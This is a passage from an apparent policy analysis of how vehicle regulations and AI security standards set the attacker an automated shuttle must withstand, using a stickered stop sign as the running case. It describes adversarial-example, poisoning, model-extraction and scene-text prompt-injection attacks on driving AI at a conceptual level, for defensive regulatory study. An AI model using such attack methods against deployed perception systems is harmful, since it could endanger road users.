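| False satellite positioning signals | 4.1, spoofing of messages by impersonation | Explicit | Verify that messages are authentic and intact |
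| Malware hidden in a LiDAR by a supplier | 27.1, hardware or software engineered to enable an attack | Good | Good practice in development |
| Poisoned training data | 12.3, manipulation of software before an update | Doubtful, since training data isn't software | Secure update procedures |

The strongest case for including the sticker is example 32.1, in which someone uses a magnet to tamper with a sensor connected to the gearbox. The magnet falsifies what the sensor measures without changing the vehicle's software, and a sticker does much the same to a camera. But the example is listed under physical manipulation of systems, and a person has to reach the vehicle to use the magnet. The listed mitigation also weighs against including the sticker, because controlling access to the shuttle does not protect a sign on a public road.

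Example 16.3 covers interference with sensors, which fits a laser attack better than a sticker on a sign. A camera pointed at an altered sign works as designed and records an accurate picture, which the neural network then misinterprets.

A road sign is a message in the everyday sense, so an examiner might also try example 4.1. But the vehicle is supposed to counter spoofed messages by checking their authenticity, and a stop sign carries no digital signature to check. Correlating data from different sources, such as the camera and a map, would help most at the junction. Annex 5 suggests this mitigation, but against people who evade monitoring systems or falsify driving data such as mileage.

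If the listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient for a risk the manufacturer has identified, the manufacturer must find another appropriate one. It is less clear whether the sticker counts as a risk under the regulation. The UNECE text defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a manufacturer could argue that paper on a signpost threatens no component. An authority could reply that the definition of risk covers any threat that exploits a vehicle's vulnerabilities and so harms somebody. The authority's reading seems better, since the weakness is in the shuttle and exploiting it could injure the cyclist. But the authority would still have to win that argument, whereas for an attack named in Annex 5 it need only point to the list.

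Annex 5 also does not specify the attacker's strength. Its examples sometimes name a tool, such as a USB stick or the magnet, but never the attacker's skill, time or number of attempts. Example 8.1 describes flooding a vehicle with "a large number of garbage data" without giving a number. The mitigations have no pass criteria either. The vehicle must have measures to detect and recover from such flooding, but there is no requirement for how much it must withstand or how quickly it must recover.

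Annex 5 is therefore a threat catalogue, the weakest of the three kinds of default, although it has legal force. Adding "altered road signs" to the list would settle whether stickers count as a threat, but the manufacturer could still assume a one-shot attacker.

The regulation goes further on cryptography, requiring cryptographic modules to be in line with consensus standards and manufacturers to justify using anything else. This rule already sets a default and allows justified departures. It works because experts maintain the standards outside the regulation. Adversarial inputs to driving systems have no equivalent standards that the regulation could cite.

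### How one authority's method could bind the others

Regulation No. 155 contains a way to turn one authority's judgement into a rule for all of them without changing Annex 5. An authority must tell the other authorities what method and criteria it will use before it grants its first approval, and again whenever it updates either.

The authority uploads this information in English to DETA, a secure UN database, at least 14 days before the approval. The upload has to be detailed enough for other authorities to understand the "minimum performance levels" the authority has adopted for each requirement and how it verifies them. The other authorities then have 14 days to comment. If the granting authority can't take a comment into account, the two sides seek clarification under the 1958 Agreement, the treaty that provides for mutual recognition of approvals. The UN working party on automated and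 connected vehicles (GRVA) must then agree on a common interpretation, and every authority has to follow it when issuing approvals.

Suppose the authority examining the shuttle decides that a risk assessment is exhaustive only if it considers an outsider with public detection models, a printer and several sticker designs. It uploads this as its minimum level. Another authority objects that an outsider with one design is enough. GRVA would have to settle this, and if it sided with the first authority, every manufacturer seeking approval would have to consider at least the outsider with several designs.

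A manufacturer might object that an interpretation can't add a threat that Annex 5 leaves out. GRVA could answer that the regulation already covers any other relevant risk, and that the interpretation only settles what is relevant. That answer would probably be enough to justify specifying a minimum attacker, because the authority needs some way to judge whether an assessment is exhaustive. It would be less convincing for a complete test with a pass mark of 1%, which looks more like a new requirement.

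The procedure also has gaps. An authority that uploads its method on the last permitted day may grant the approval just as the comment period ends. Authorities share a method before the first approval but not before each later one, so if the first vehicle had no ADS, others may not see how the authority treats stickers. If nobody comments, GRVA has no disagreement to settle. Authorities with lenient criteria are unlikely to draw attention to them, and others can find little to dispute in a general statement such as "we check that the risk assessment is complete".

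Authorities can also review one another's past approvals. Each authority uploads its approvals and the supporting documents within 14 days, and other countries may study them and raise diverging views. A country that receives the shuttle could find out this way that the risk assessment left out the outsider, but the shuttle would already have its approval.

There is little public evidence of how often authorities use any of this. The Vehicle Certification Agency directs suppliers to the regulation's interpretation document for guidance on using contracts to deal with supply chain risks, so shared guidance does influence what an authority expects of a manufacturer. This doesn't show that the guidance grew out of a dispute over a particular approval, or that the same would happen with an attacker's capability. The agency also warns suppliers that security requirements may differ between manufacturers,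 which suggests that a good deal still depends on the individual case.

### The 2026 rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the UN Regulation on automated driving systems (ADS) and its companion, the Global Technical Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) identifies the adopted text of the UN Regulation as WP.29/2026/137 with the amendments in WP.29-199-07, which also gave the regulation the number 185. GlobalAutoRegs lists the vehicles it covers as cars, buses, goods vehicles and light four-wheeled vehicles.

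After the forum voted for the UN Regulation, the United Nations (2026) issued a treaty notice on 30 July 2026 giving the countries in the 1958 Agreement six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than one-fifth of them object, so the UN News report that the rules would enter into force in about a month can't be right for this regulation. The Global Technical Regulation follows a different process. The US road-safety regulator's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026) explains that the forum's vote formally establishes such a regulation, and each country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of it, or gives written notice that it can't.

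At the centre of both is the safety case. Sidley, describing the January 2026 draft of the Global Technical Regulation, explains that the manufacturer has to show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and real roads. The authority can judge whether the test environment is suitable and may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. In that draft, the duties that bear on the junction are general:

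- the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause a collision"
- the ADS must detect and respond to objects and events relevant to the driving task
- if a collision is unavoidable, the ADS must aim to make it less severe

The draft set no objective, quantitative performance requirements for these duties. A stop sign with stickers on it is still a relevant object, so a shuttle that ignores it fails the second duty, just as it would if it ignored a muddy sign. The driving rules therefore suit the sticker case better than Regulation No. 155 does, because nobody has to prove that a sticker is a cyber threat. But they treat a deliberate act like any other event, so they do not help an authority decide whether the manufacturer should test one sticker or thirty, or whether to assume that the person who designed the stickers knew the camera's software.

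The two regimes overlap. According to minutes summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026), in April 2026 the UN task force on cybersecurity reviewed the cyber and software requirements in the Global Technical Regulation and considered a proposal on the remote operation of ADS. Where both regimes apply, the shuttle's manufacturer will submit a risk assessment under one and a safety case under the other, possibly from different teams. An examiner should compare the attacker assumed in each, because if each team leaves the sticker to the other, the shuttle could obtain both approvals without anyone having tested it against a sticker.

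A guidance document could help with this. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the May 2026 draft covers the structure of the safety case, confirmatory tests and incident reporting, and its drafters expected to restructure and refine it for GRVA's September 2026 session. The document may not introduce new obligations. Including an example safety case for altered signs would give every examiner the same starting point, but a manufacturer could decline to follow it. The example would therefore be weaker than a common interpretation under Regulation No. 155, which authorities have to apply. A follow-up working group is due to first meet in December 2026, and the agenda on GlobalAutoRegs includes reports on ADS approvals and the safety-case provisions.

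### What a careful driver would do

The UN Regulation sets the safety level for an ADS at that of a "competent and careful human driver". In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance on this level, which is summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Under the proposal, the manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies the level, taking national differences into account. The manufacturer could refer to a model driver or to a description of how such drivers behave.

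Either approach should give the same answer for the stickered stop sign, since a careful driver can read the sign and stops. Comparing the system with a careful driver therefore provides the expected behaviour for a test, which is half of an acceptance criterion. The comparison works less well when the attack also affects people. If somebody has sawn off the sign, a careful driver who knows the junction may stop while a visitor drives through, and the manufacturer would have to explain which driver it is using as the benchmark.

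The comparison with a careful driver doesn't specify which attacker the shuttle must withstand. A manufacturer could show that the shuttle matches a careful driver at reading signs with mud, snow and graffiti on them, but never test it on a sign that somebody has altered on purpose. The manufacturer could also treat the safety level as an average over all driving, so a shuttle that avoids many ordinary collisions could still meet that level despite failures under attack.

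EU law uses an average of this kind. The European Commission's 2022 regulation defines unreasonable risk as an "overall level of risk" higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Suppose that in ten million passes through the junction on the shuttle's route, a human driver would injure one person and the shuttle, in ordinary driving, would injure 0.5. Someone puts up a sticker that always makes the shuttle miss the stop, but the shuttle encounters it only once in those ten million passes, and one missed stop in 20 injures somebody. The sticker adds 0.05 injuries, bringing the total to 0.55, still well below the human figure. The shuttle's risk is therefore not unreasonable under the definition, even though its camera fails against every such sticker. The result depends on the assumed number of attacks, as it does with a pass mark based on how often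 signs are altered, so an authority that wants evidence about stickers has to ask for it separately.

### Reporting an attack

If manufacturers reported attacks reliably, authorities could adjust the assumed attacker over time. Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to report at least once a year on what their monitoring has found, including new cyberattacks, and to confirm that their defences still work. The new ADS rules also require them to report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

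A sticker probably would not appear in either report. The draft guidance on cybersecurity incidents listed a compromised electronic control unit and a manipulated control channel. A sticker causes neither, because every computer in the shuttle keeps running its proper software. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to replace the first with any identified cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit, delete the second, and align reporting with Regulation No. 155 where it applies. The proposed wording is broader and might include a sticker that fools the camera's control unit, but only if somebody has found the sticker and considers it a cybersecurity threat.

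Attacks that make a vehicle stop may also go unreported. An occurrence is reportable if an ADS fails to reach a "mitigated risk condition" when it needs to. In comments on the draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the engineering standards body SAE pointed out that this item requires no report when the vehicle reaches that condition but stops in an unsafe place. If somebody jams the LiDAR and the shuttle halts in the middle of the junction, it has still reached the condition, and the authority won't hear about the event unless it is reportable for another reason.

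### The EU rules for the shuttle and for car parks

The shuttle falls under the European Commission's 2022 regulation as a "hub-to-hub" vehicle, one that carries passengers on a predefined route with fixed start and end points. The regulation's definitions again cover the sticker as a weakness of the camera but not as an attack. They define operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from insufficiencies such as missed detections, from disturbances such as fog or infrastructure, and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse/errors" by occupants and other road users. Someone who climbs a ladder to alter a sign is not really making an error, and may not be a road user in the intended sense. But the missed stop sign is still a missed detection, so the manufacturer can't disregard it on the grounds that someone else committed a crime.

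The manufacturer must submit its acceptance criteria, an explanation of how it selected the nominal, critical and failure scenarios, and a description of the vehicle's protection against "simple unauthorised activation/operation". The word "simple" is one of the few indications in these rules of how capable an attacker might be. It describes a weak attacker who uses the vehicle's controls, rather than one who acts on the road.

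In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed rules for automated valet parking, in which a vehicle parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. Until then the EU had allowed driverless vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations a year for each type. The amendment is a step towards lifting that limit, starting with valet parking, and the Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) deals with such vehicles in unlimited series. The shuttle is still subject to the limit, which also restricts how many vehicles a single sticker design could fool.

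The parking rules are much closer to a complete test than anything in Regulation No. 155. They prescribe scenarios, including one where testers place an object at up to eight locations, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The vehicle must avoid all collisions with obstacles in its path. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria from the regulation's requirements and may request additional scenarios. It could presumably request one with an altered sign if the car park has signs the vehicle must obey.

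Another provision is closer to the case of the altered sign. It requires that, where the parking system relies on information from outside the vehicle, the "availability, compatibility and security" of that information be ensured. The system may use localisation markers, which can be printed patterns on a wall that the camera reads to work out its position. A sticker over such a marker would put the security of that information in doubt, much as a sticker on a stop sign would. The manufacturer alone is responsible for compliance, even if another company runs the car park. But the provision does not specify an attacker, and taken literally it requires security against everyone, including someone who physically destroys a marker. An authority will have to accept less than that, and the regulation leaves it to decide what level of security is enough.

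The manufacturer specifies the test object, which is the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system "is able to detect and react to". A system with poorer detection could therefore face an easier test, unless the authority objects to the manufacturer's choice. A rule that required testing each shuttle against the strongest attacker it can withstand would have the same fault, and every shuttle would pass.

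## What draft standards on attack feasibility and AI security would add

The vehicle rules leave it to the manufacturer and the examiner to decide how strong an attacker to assume, but standards bodies are drafting documents that address this more directly. ISO/SAE PAS 8475 covers vehicles and would let a company specify in advance how difficult an attack should be to carry out. The European draft prEN 18282 covers attacks on AI systems, including altered inputs, but it supports a law that mostly doesn't apply directly to vehicles.

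### A target for the stop sign

PAS 8475 supplements ISO/SAE 21434 and introduces targeted attack feasibility (TAF). *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) describes TAF as the attack feasibility rating that engineers want after they have applied security controls.

In an ordinary TARA, the team rates whatever design it has. Suppose the shuttle's manufacturer buys its camera from a supplier and finds that an outsider can make a working sticker in a week. That attack scored 8 points in the earlier example, so its feasibility is high. The manufacturer can ask for a better camera or accept the risk and write a claim, and its analysis is complete either way. If the contract had set a target of medium feasibility, the supplier would not have delivered what it promised. Medium starts at 14 points in the standard's example values, so the supplier would have to make the attack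 at least 6 points harder.

A target also identifies a group of attackers the system should withstand. If no attack on the stop sign may rate above medium, then every attack that scores 13 points or fewer should fail, including those by the persistent attacker with published methods and a printer. TAF therefore comes close to setting a minimum attacker capability. However, a supplier could reach the target in two very different ways.

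| Camera | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first built | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | High |
| Improved, so that a working sticker takes an expert up to a month | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 14 | Medium |
| As first built, but the supplier assumes the attacker needs confidential details | 1 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 15 | Medium |

The unchanged camera scores better than the improved one. A supplier can therefore meet a target expressed in feasibility points by changing its description of the attacker, unless the target comes with a rule about evidence. Breier and Hou recommend one such rule, which is to treat knowledge as public unless there is evidence that it isn't.

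TAF also lets a customer keep its design confidential. In *Overview of PAS 8475*, Lightman gives the example of a customer whose product has a secure gateway protecting a component. The customer gives the component's supplier a rating of TAF 1 for the communication path, meaning that security measures must reduce the feasibility of an attack to medium, but doesn't share the architecture. Such a rating would help with the sticker test that the manufacturer and the supplier each assume the other has run, because the supplier would have to achieve a stated result. But the supplier can control only whether the camera misreads the sign. Whether the shuttle then enters the junction depends on its tracking, map and planning software, so the manufacturer would need a separate target for the whole vehicle.

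Nobody has to set either target. Lightman, who co-chairs the project, describes TAF as informative only, and Wooderson expected it to appear in an informative annex, which gives guidance but imposes no requirements. In Lightman's example, the customer chooses the level and no authority reviews the choice. A manufacturer could wait until it knows its camera scores 14 and then announce a target of medium. The EU parking rules have the same weakness because they let the manufacturer choose the test object.

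The document is also late. The joint working group of ISO and SAE started on it in November 2022. In December 2025, Wooderson expected publication in the first quarter of 2026, but the July 2026 edition from ISO/SAE is still a draft. Wooderson explains that a publicly available specification (PAS) lasts three years after publication and can be extended once, for three more.

### Assurance levels

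PAS 8475 also develops the cybersecurity assurance level (CAL), which determines how thoroughly engineers must work. Lightman lists three levels: basic, intermediate and advanced. The level affects which activities a team carries out, how deep and formal those activities are, and how independent the people who check them are. The team assigns a level to each cybersecurity goal based on the attack's impact and vector. Requirements derived from the goal inherit its level, and engineers develop each component to the highest level among its requirements.

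Wooderson (2026), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, proposes using the levels to decide who may assess the work. The lowest level requires no assessment. At the middle level, the assessor can't have the same direct superior as the team that did the work. At the highest, the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and the authority to release the product. That assessor would have less reason to overlook a missing attack path, and leaving one out is the easiest way for an analysis to make the sticker seem harmless.

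A CAL is also harder to manipulate than a feasibility score. According to Lightman, it should be based on stable factors and not directly on risk, which can change over time. The two analysts who disagreed about whether the attacker needs confidential knowledge would assign the same CAL, because it doesn't depend on the attacker's knowledge. It does depend on the attack vector, however, and analysts can reasonably classify a sticker on a road sign as either physical or adjacent. If the final document requires less rigour against physical attacks, the sticker could get a low CAL even though the attack could injure a cyclist.

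Even a high level doesn't specify an attacker, so an independent assessor could approve thorough tests that assume only a one-shot attacker. The draft's examples of verification activities include penetration testing, fuzz testing and static analysis, but none are specific to machine-learning models. Fuzz testing, which feeds a component large numbers of unexpected inputs, has the same limits as other random testing.

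Wooderson acknowledges that a single definition of rigour is difficult to apply at every tier of the supply chain, and suggests separate profiles for vehicles, control units, software and hardware. Companies at each tier could agree on their own profile. A profile for camera software could include a sticker test, which would make it much more useful for the shuttle than the general document. The working group is also preparing a technical report on verification and validation, TR 8477, but it too will be informative, meaning that it will not set requirements.

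### Adversarial examples in the AI Act

The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, settles one matter that UN Regulation No. 155 leaves open. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must withstand unauthorised outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how a system is used, what it outputs or how well it performs. The paragraph names five problems specific to AI:

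- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components
- adversarial examples or model evasion, which it describes as inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

A sticker designed to hide a stop sign is such an input. If Article 15 applied to the shuttle, its manufacturer could no longer argue that paper on a signpost is not a cyber threat.

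The manufacturer could still argue about which defences it needs. The technical solutions must include measures against these attacks only "where appropriate", and they must suit the circumstances and the risks. This flexibility makes sense for a shuttle that stops at every recorded stop sign on its route whatever its camera sees, since training the camera on stickers might add little. But the wording would also let a manufacturer call a measure inappropriate because, in its view, a sticker attack requires confidential knowledge, an argument that doesn't identify any real protection.

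Article 15 is a threat catalogue because it doesn't specify the attacker's skill, budget or number of attempts. It requires the provider (the company that places the system on the market) to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not its accuracy under attack. The Commission must encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, which could eventually include a shared test for altered road signs.

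AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, adds extraction, side-channel, supply-chain and denial-of-service attacks, and warns that its list isn't exhaustive either. Extraction is relevant to the stop-sign example because, according to the guide, an attacker who learns enough about a model from its responses can build a similar one and use it to prepare evasion attacks on the original. A manufacturer that claims points for keeping its software confidential should therefore show that an attacker couldn't copy the camera's behaviour by, for instance, buying the same camera and showing it thousands of signs.

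### How Article 15 reaches a vehicle

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to the shuttle. Annex I of the AI Act divides EU product laws into two sections. Products covered by Section A must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems as well as their own rules. Vehicle type-approval law is in Section B, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply. A recital, or explanatory passage, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that AI systems in Section B products are "for most purposes, not directly subject to that Regulation".

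The requirements have to take effect through vehicle law instead. The AI Act amended the EU's main laws on vehicle approval and vehicle safety so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components. The 2022 regulation on automated driving is one such set of rules. Article 15 would affect the shuttle's approval only if the Commission wrote a corresponding requirement into that regulation or another act under vehicle law. The approval authority would then apply that vehicle rule.

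How much would carry over into the sectoral acts is uncertain. The Commission could take adversarial examples into account and decide that the existing duty to detect relevant objects already covers them. The recital suggests a stronger outcome, in which the sectoral acts incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, but it sets no date beyond "in due course".

The omnibus, which amends the AI Act, left this arrangement for vehicles in place. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), from ERTICO, a European partnership on intelligent transport, identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. It gives 2 August 2028 as the date when high-risk duties take effect for AI in products such as vehicle safety components. The shuttle's manufacturer may find that nothing changes on that date, because the duties mostly don't apply to vehicles directly.

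The omnibus makes a firmer arrangement for machinery. It moves machinery from Section A to Section B, which puts factory robots under the same kind of sectoral approach as vehicles. But its recitals also call for the Commission to write the AI Act's relevant requirements into machinery law, with effect by 2 August 2028, and let manufacturers rely on the AI Act's standards in the meantime. The recital on Section B products in general contains no such deadline.

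The omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. An AI system now qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, but not if it solely provides functions such as user assistance, convenience or automation. The shuttle's sign recognition should qualify, since failing to stop can injure someone. A camera that only displays speed limits to a human driver is less certain to qualify. A manufacturer might argue that an ADS solely provides automation, but this would be hard to defend for the part that decides whether to stop at a junction.

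Real-world testing may be the most immediate opportunity. The omnibus lets member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in Section B products to check it against Articles 8 to 15, even though those articles don't otherwise bind the products directly. A country that allows these tests must adopt a framework for them and notify the Commission. It could then test a shuttle's response to altered signs under supervision, which would produce the evidence that a later vehicle rule would need.

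### prEN 18282 and its objective criteria

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18282 to help companies meet the cybersecurity aim stated in Article 15. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft covers organisational and technical measures for high-risk AI systems throughout their life. A company would identify the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then choose measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each type of attack. The draft does not cover conventional cybersecurity.

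According to its scope, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a goal related to a vulnerability, which suggests a pass mark. It has one clause on acceptance criteria and another on the attacker knowledge to assume in adversarial tests, but both are short. The clause on attacker knowledge begins on the same page as those on identifying attacks and designing tests, and the clause on acceptance criteria begins on a page with four other headings. A standard covering every kind of AI system is unlikely to have room in such short clauses to set the distances, sticker designs and number of runs for a road-sign test.

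If one of the draft's techniques isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may also use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. A default threat model would allow the same kind of justified departure, but the draft applies this principle to the defence, not the attacker.

The draft's definition of an adversarial example might not cover the sticker on the stop sign. It describes an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a typical one, and the draft illustrates it with artificial noise patterns. In the earlier calculation, the sticker on 5% of the image was 37 times larger than the change the certificate covered, so a manufacturer might argue that it isn't small. Article 15 has no such size limit. The draft's separate definition of model evasion is broad enough to include the sticker, since it covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular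 inputs. Deleting "small" from the definition of an adversarial example would remove the difficulty.

The draft covers text in the scene better. It defines indirect prompt injection as embedding instructions in data that an AI system later processes. Its examples are documents, web content and retrieved information, but a misleading placard would fit the definition if the shuttle's vision-language model treated the words as instructions.

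DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a listing by the German standards institute, describes the planned standard as "not specific to any particular sector" and shows that the public enquiry on the draft ran until 15 July 2026. The draft can also apply to AI systems that the Act doesn't classify as high-risk, so the shuttle's manufacturer could follow it voluntarily. An authority might accept the result as evidence, but would need another legal basis to demand it.

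CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date and lists the draft as not yet harmonised. A standard is harmonised once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, and products that follow it are then presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. That presumption would be of little use to the shuttle's manufacturer until vehicle law also adopts the requirement.

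It may already be too late to add a minimum attacker to the first edition of prEN 18282. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure that lets AI standards skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, with comments from the enquiry going into the next version. prEN 18282 may not take this route, since a related standard on quality management did go through a formal vote, which CEN-CENELEC lists as closing in June 2026.

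### General guidance on AI security

Other AI security documents supply lists and vocabulary. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute's EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, and calls for developers and operators to analyse threats, including those specific to AI. ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. The draft prEN 18282 takes its definition of data poisoning from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, so a change in one could affect the other.

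The NIST taxonomy is more helpful for describing an attacker, because a supplier and an authority can use it to agree on what "black-box" means before they debate whether a black-box attacker is strong enough. It doesn't recommend one attacker for all systems, and it shouldn't, because it covers systems as different as phishing detectors and chatbots.

| Document | Strength of default | Position for the shuttle | Left to the manufacturer |
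|---|---|---|---|
| PAS 8475, assurance levels | None, since they set the rigour of the work | Draft specification | Which attacks and attackers to consider |
| PAS 8475, targeted attack feasibility | Could express a minimum attacker capability | Informative annex in a draft | Whether to set a target, its level and the evidence for it |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Threat catalogue | Indirect, through later vehicle rules | Which measures are appropriate, and against whom |
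| prEN 18282 | Threat catalogue with general clauses on testing | Draft, voluntary for vehicles | How to apply the tests to signs, sensors and driving |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Threat catalogue | Voluntary | The attacker's capability and the pass mark |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Threat catalogue | Voluntary guidance | The attacker's capability and the pass mark |
| NIST taxonomy | Threat catalogue, with terms for describing attackers | Voluntary guidance | Which attacker to assume |

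A careful manufacturer could combine these documents by taking adversarial examples from Article 15, describing the attacker as black-box in NIST's terms, and giving its camera supplier a target of medium. The supplier would then know much more than it would from a contract for a "robust" camera. But they would still have to agree on how many sticker designs the attacker may try. Otherwise, a supplier that tested one design could meet the same written target as one that tested thirty.

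## How other fields and standards choose the opponent

Other industries have had to specify their attackers in detail, as a threat model does when it limits how many sticker designs an attacker may try. The US nuclear regulator tells power plants how large an armed force they must hold off. Makers of bank-card chips have agreed with testing laboratories how much effort a thief may put into breaking one. Elsewhere, a standard describes several attackers and the company chooses among them.

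### The attack a nuclear plant must withstand

A design basis threat describes the attackers a nuclear plant's security must be able to stop. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance advises each state to define the threat based on its own assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had such threats in its rules since 1979, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*.

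The public version is section 73.1 of the NRC's rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*. For sabotage, it describes attackers who:

- have good training, including military skills, and are willing to kill or be killed
- know enough to find the equipment they need to destroy
- can attack as one group or several, through one entry point or many
- carry automatic weapons, explosives and incapacitating agents
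- have help from an insider, who may pass on information, disable alarms or join in the violence

The plant must also protect against bombs in land vehicles and boats, and against "a cyber attack", which the public text describes no more specifically than a threat catalogue would.

The section doesn't give the number of attackers or the size of the bombs. The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, reported in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) that the NRC put these details in orders to the plants and kept them from the public because they could help someone plan an attack. Each plant then writes a security plan, which the NRC approves and tests with mock attacks. The mock attackers may use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. The NRC therefore sets the minimum attacker capability that plants must defend against, but leaves the barriers, guards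 and strategy to the operator.

The NRC limits the design basis threat to something less than the worst attack it can imagine. Plants don't have to defend against an "enemy of the United States", an exclusion that dates from 1967, when officials worried that Cuba might attack a reactor in Florida. They also don't have to repel an attack from the air, which the NRC considers mainly the federal government's responsibility. A person with a saw is outside the shuttle's threat model for a similar reason, although it is less clear who is responsible for stopping that person.

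### How the NRC revised the attackers' weapons

The NRC has usually changed its design basis threat after an attack. After the World Trade Center bombing and an intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993, it added vehicle bombs. It issued a tougher version in April 2003, 19 months after the September 2001 attacks, and gave plants until October 2004 to put their new defences in place.

The Government Accountability Office examined the 2003 revision and found the process generally logical. NRC specialists started from intelligence reports and screened each weapon or tactic by asking what kind of group had used it, whether the group had used it in a stable country or a civil war, how easily people could obtain it, and how well guarded the target had been. They based the number of attackers on the size of known terrorist cells. A body setting a default for driving could ask much the same questions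 about stickers and lasers, though most of the answers would have to come from experiments.

When the specialists sent out a draft for comment, the plants' trade body objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, partly because some sites had too little land to keep a larger one at a safe distance. It also objected to several weapons and estimated that defending against one of them would cost each site $1 million to $7 million initially and up to $2 million a year afterward. The specialists then reduced the bomb to the size the trade body had proposed and removed several weapons. The commissioners who run the NRC removed two more, including one that the specialists had described as a staple of terrorist arsenals since the 1970s.

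NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not to the industry's objections. The auditors' criticism was that nobody could tell whether this was true, because the same specialists had assessed the threat and collected the industry's comments at the same time. The commissioners also had no explicit criteria for what a private security force could reasonably be expected to defend against. The report recommended giving the two tasks to different offices and writing down the criteria.

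In its reply to Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2006) said it had already separated the tasks. It refused to adopt criteria, arguing that detailed ones could unduly restrict the commissioners' authority to decide. This refusal is hard to defend because, without criteria, an outsider can't tell whether a weapon was left out of the threat because terrorists are unlikely to have it or because better armour is too expensive. Cost is a legitimate reason to leave a weapon out, but outsiders should be able to tell when it was the reason. If publishing the criteria would help an attacker, the NRC could keep them secret along with the other details.

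Much of the choice of opponent is a policy decision. The US Department of Energy and the NRC have separate design basis threats for comparable sites. Their officials used similar intelligence, but the Department assumes attackers with weapons and other capabilities that the NRC's attackers lack. A standards body could likewise collect excellent evidence on sticker attacks and still have to decide how many attempts to allow the attacker.

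One commissioner preferred a larger vehicle bomb and suggested letting sites without enough land defend against a smaller one by exemption. This resembles a default threat model with justified departures, and it would have kept the industry's difficulty at a few sites from reducing the threat that every site had to defend against. The other commissioners didn't adopt the proposal.

Congress then passed a law in 2005 requiring the NRC to consider 12 factors in its next revision, including modern weapons and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of a plant (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2005) proposed to turn its 2003 orders into a general rule. The final version covered attacks by land, water and the internet but still not by air, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*. In 2009 the NRC did require procedures for responding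 to specific aircraft threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014), so a plant has to prepare for such an attack but doesn't have to stop it.

### A fixed threat with weaker tests

Early mock attacks showed that setting a design basis threat didn't ensure that plants could withstand it. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants, and 27 had failed to stop the mock attackers from reaching their goal, even though their owners had strengthened security before the tests, according to Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*. Lyman, a long-standing critic of the NRC at the Union of Concerned Scientists, adds that the industry responded by pressing the NRC to close the programme, which it did that summer.

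The NRC later ran more frequent and more realistic tests, but the guards may have received information about the planned scenario before one of the mock attacks the government auditors watched. A shuttle manufacturer that learned which stickers an authority planned to use would have the same advantage.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June 2026, would keep the design basis threat as the standard for plant security but change how plants meet it. A plant would no longer have to keep at least ten armed responders. It would run two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each member of a shift would take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of annually, although the plant would still hold at least one a year. The NRC estimates that the package, which also covers subjects such as drug testing, would save the industry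 between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 12 January 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

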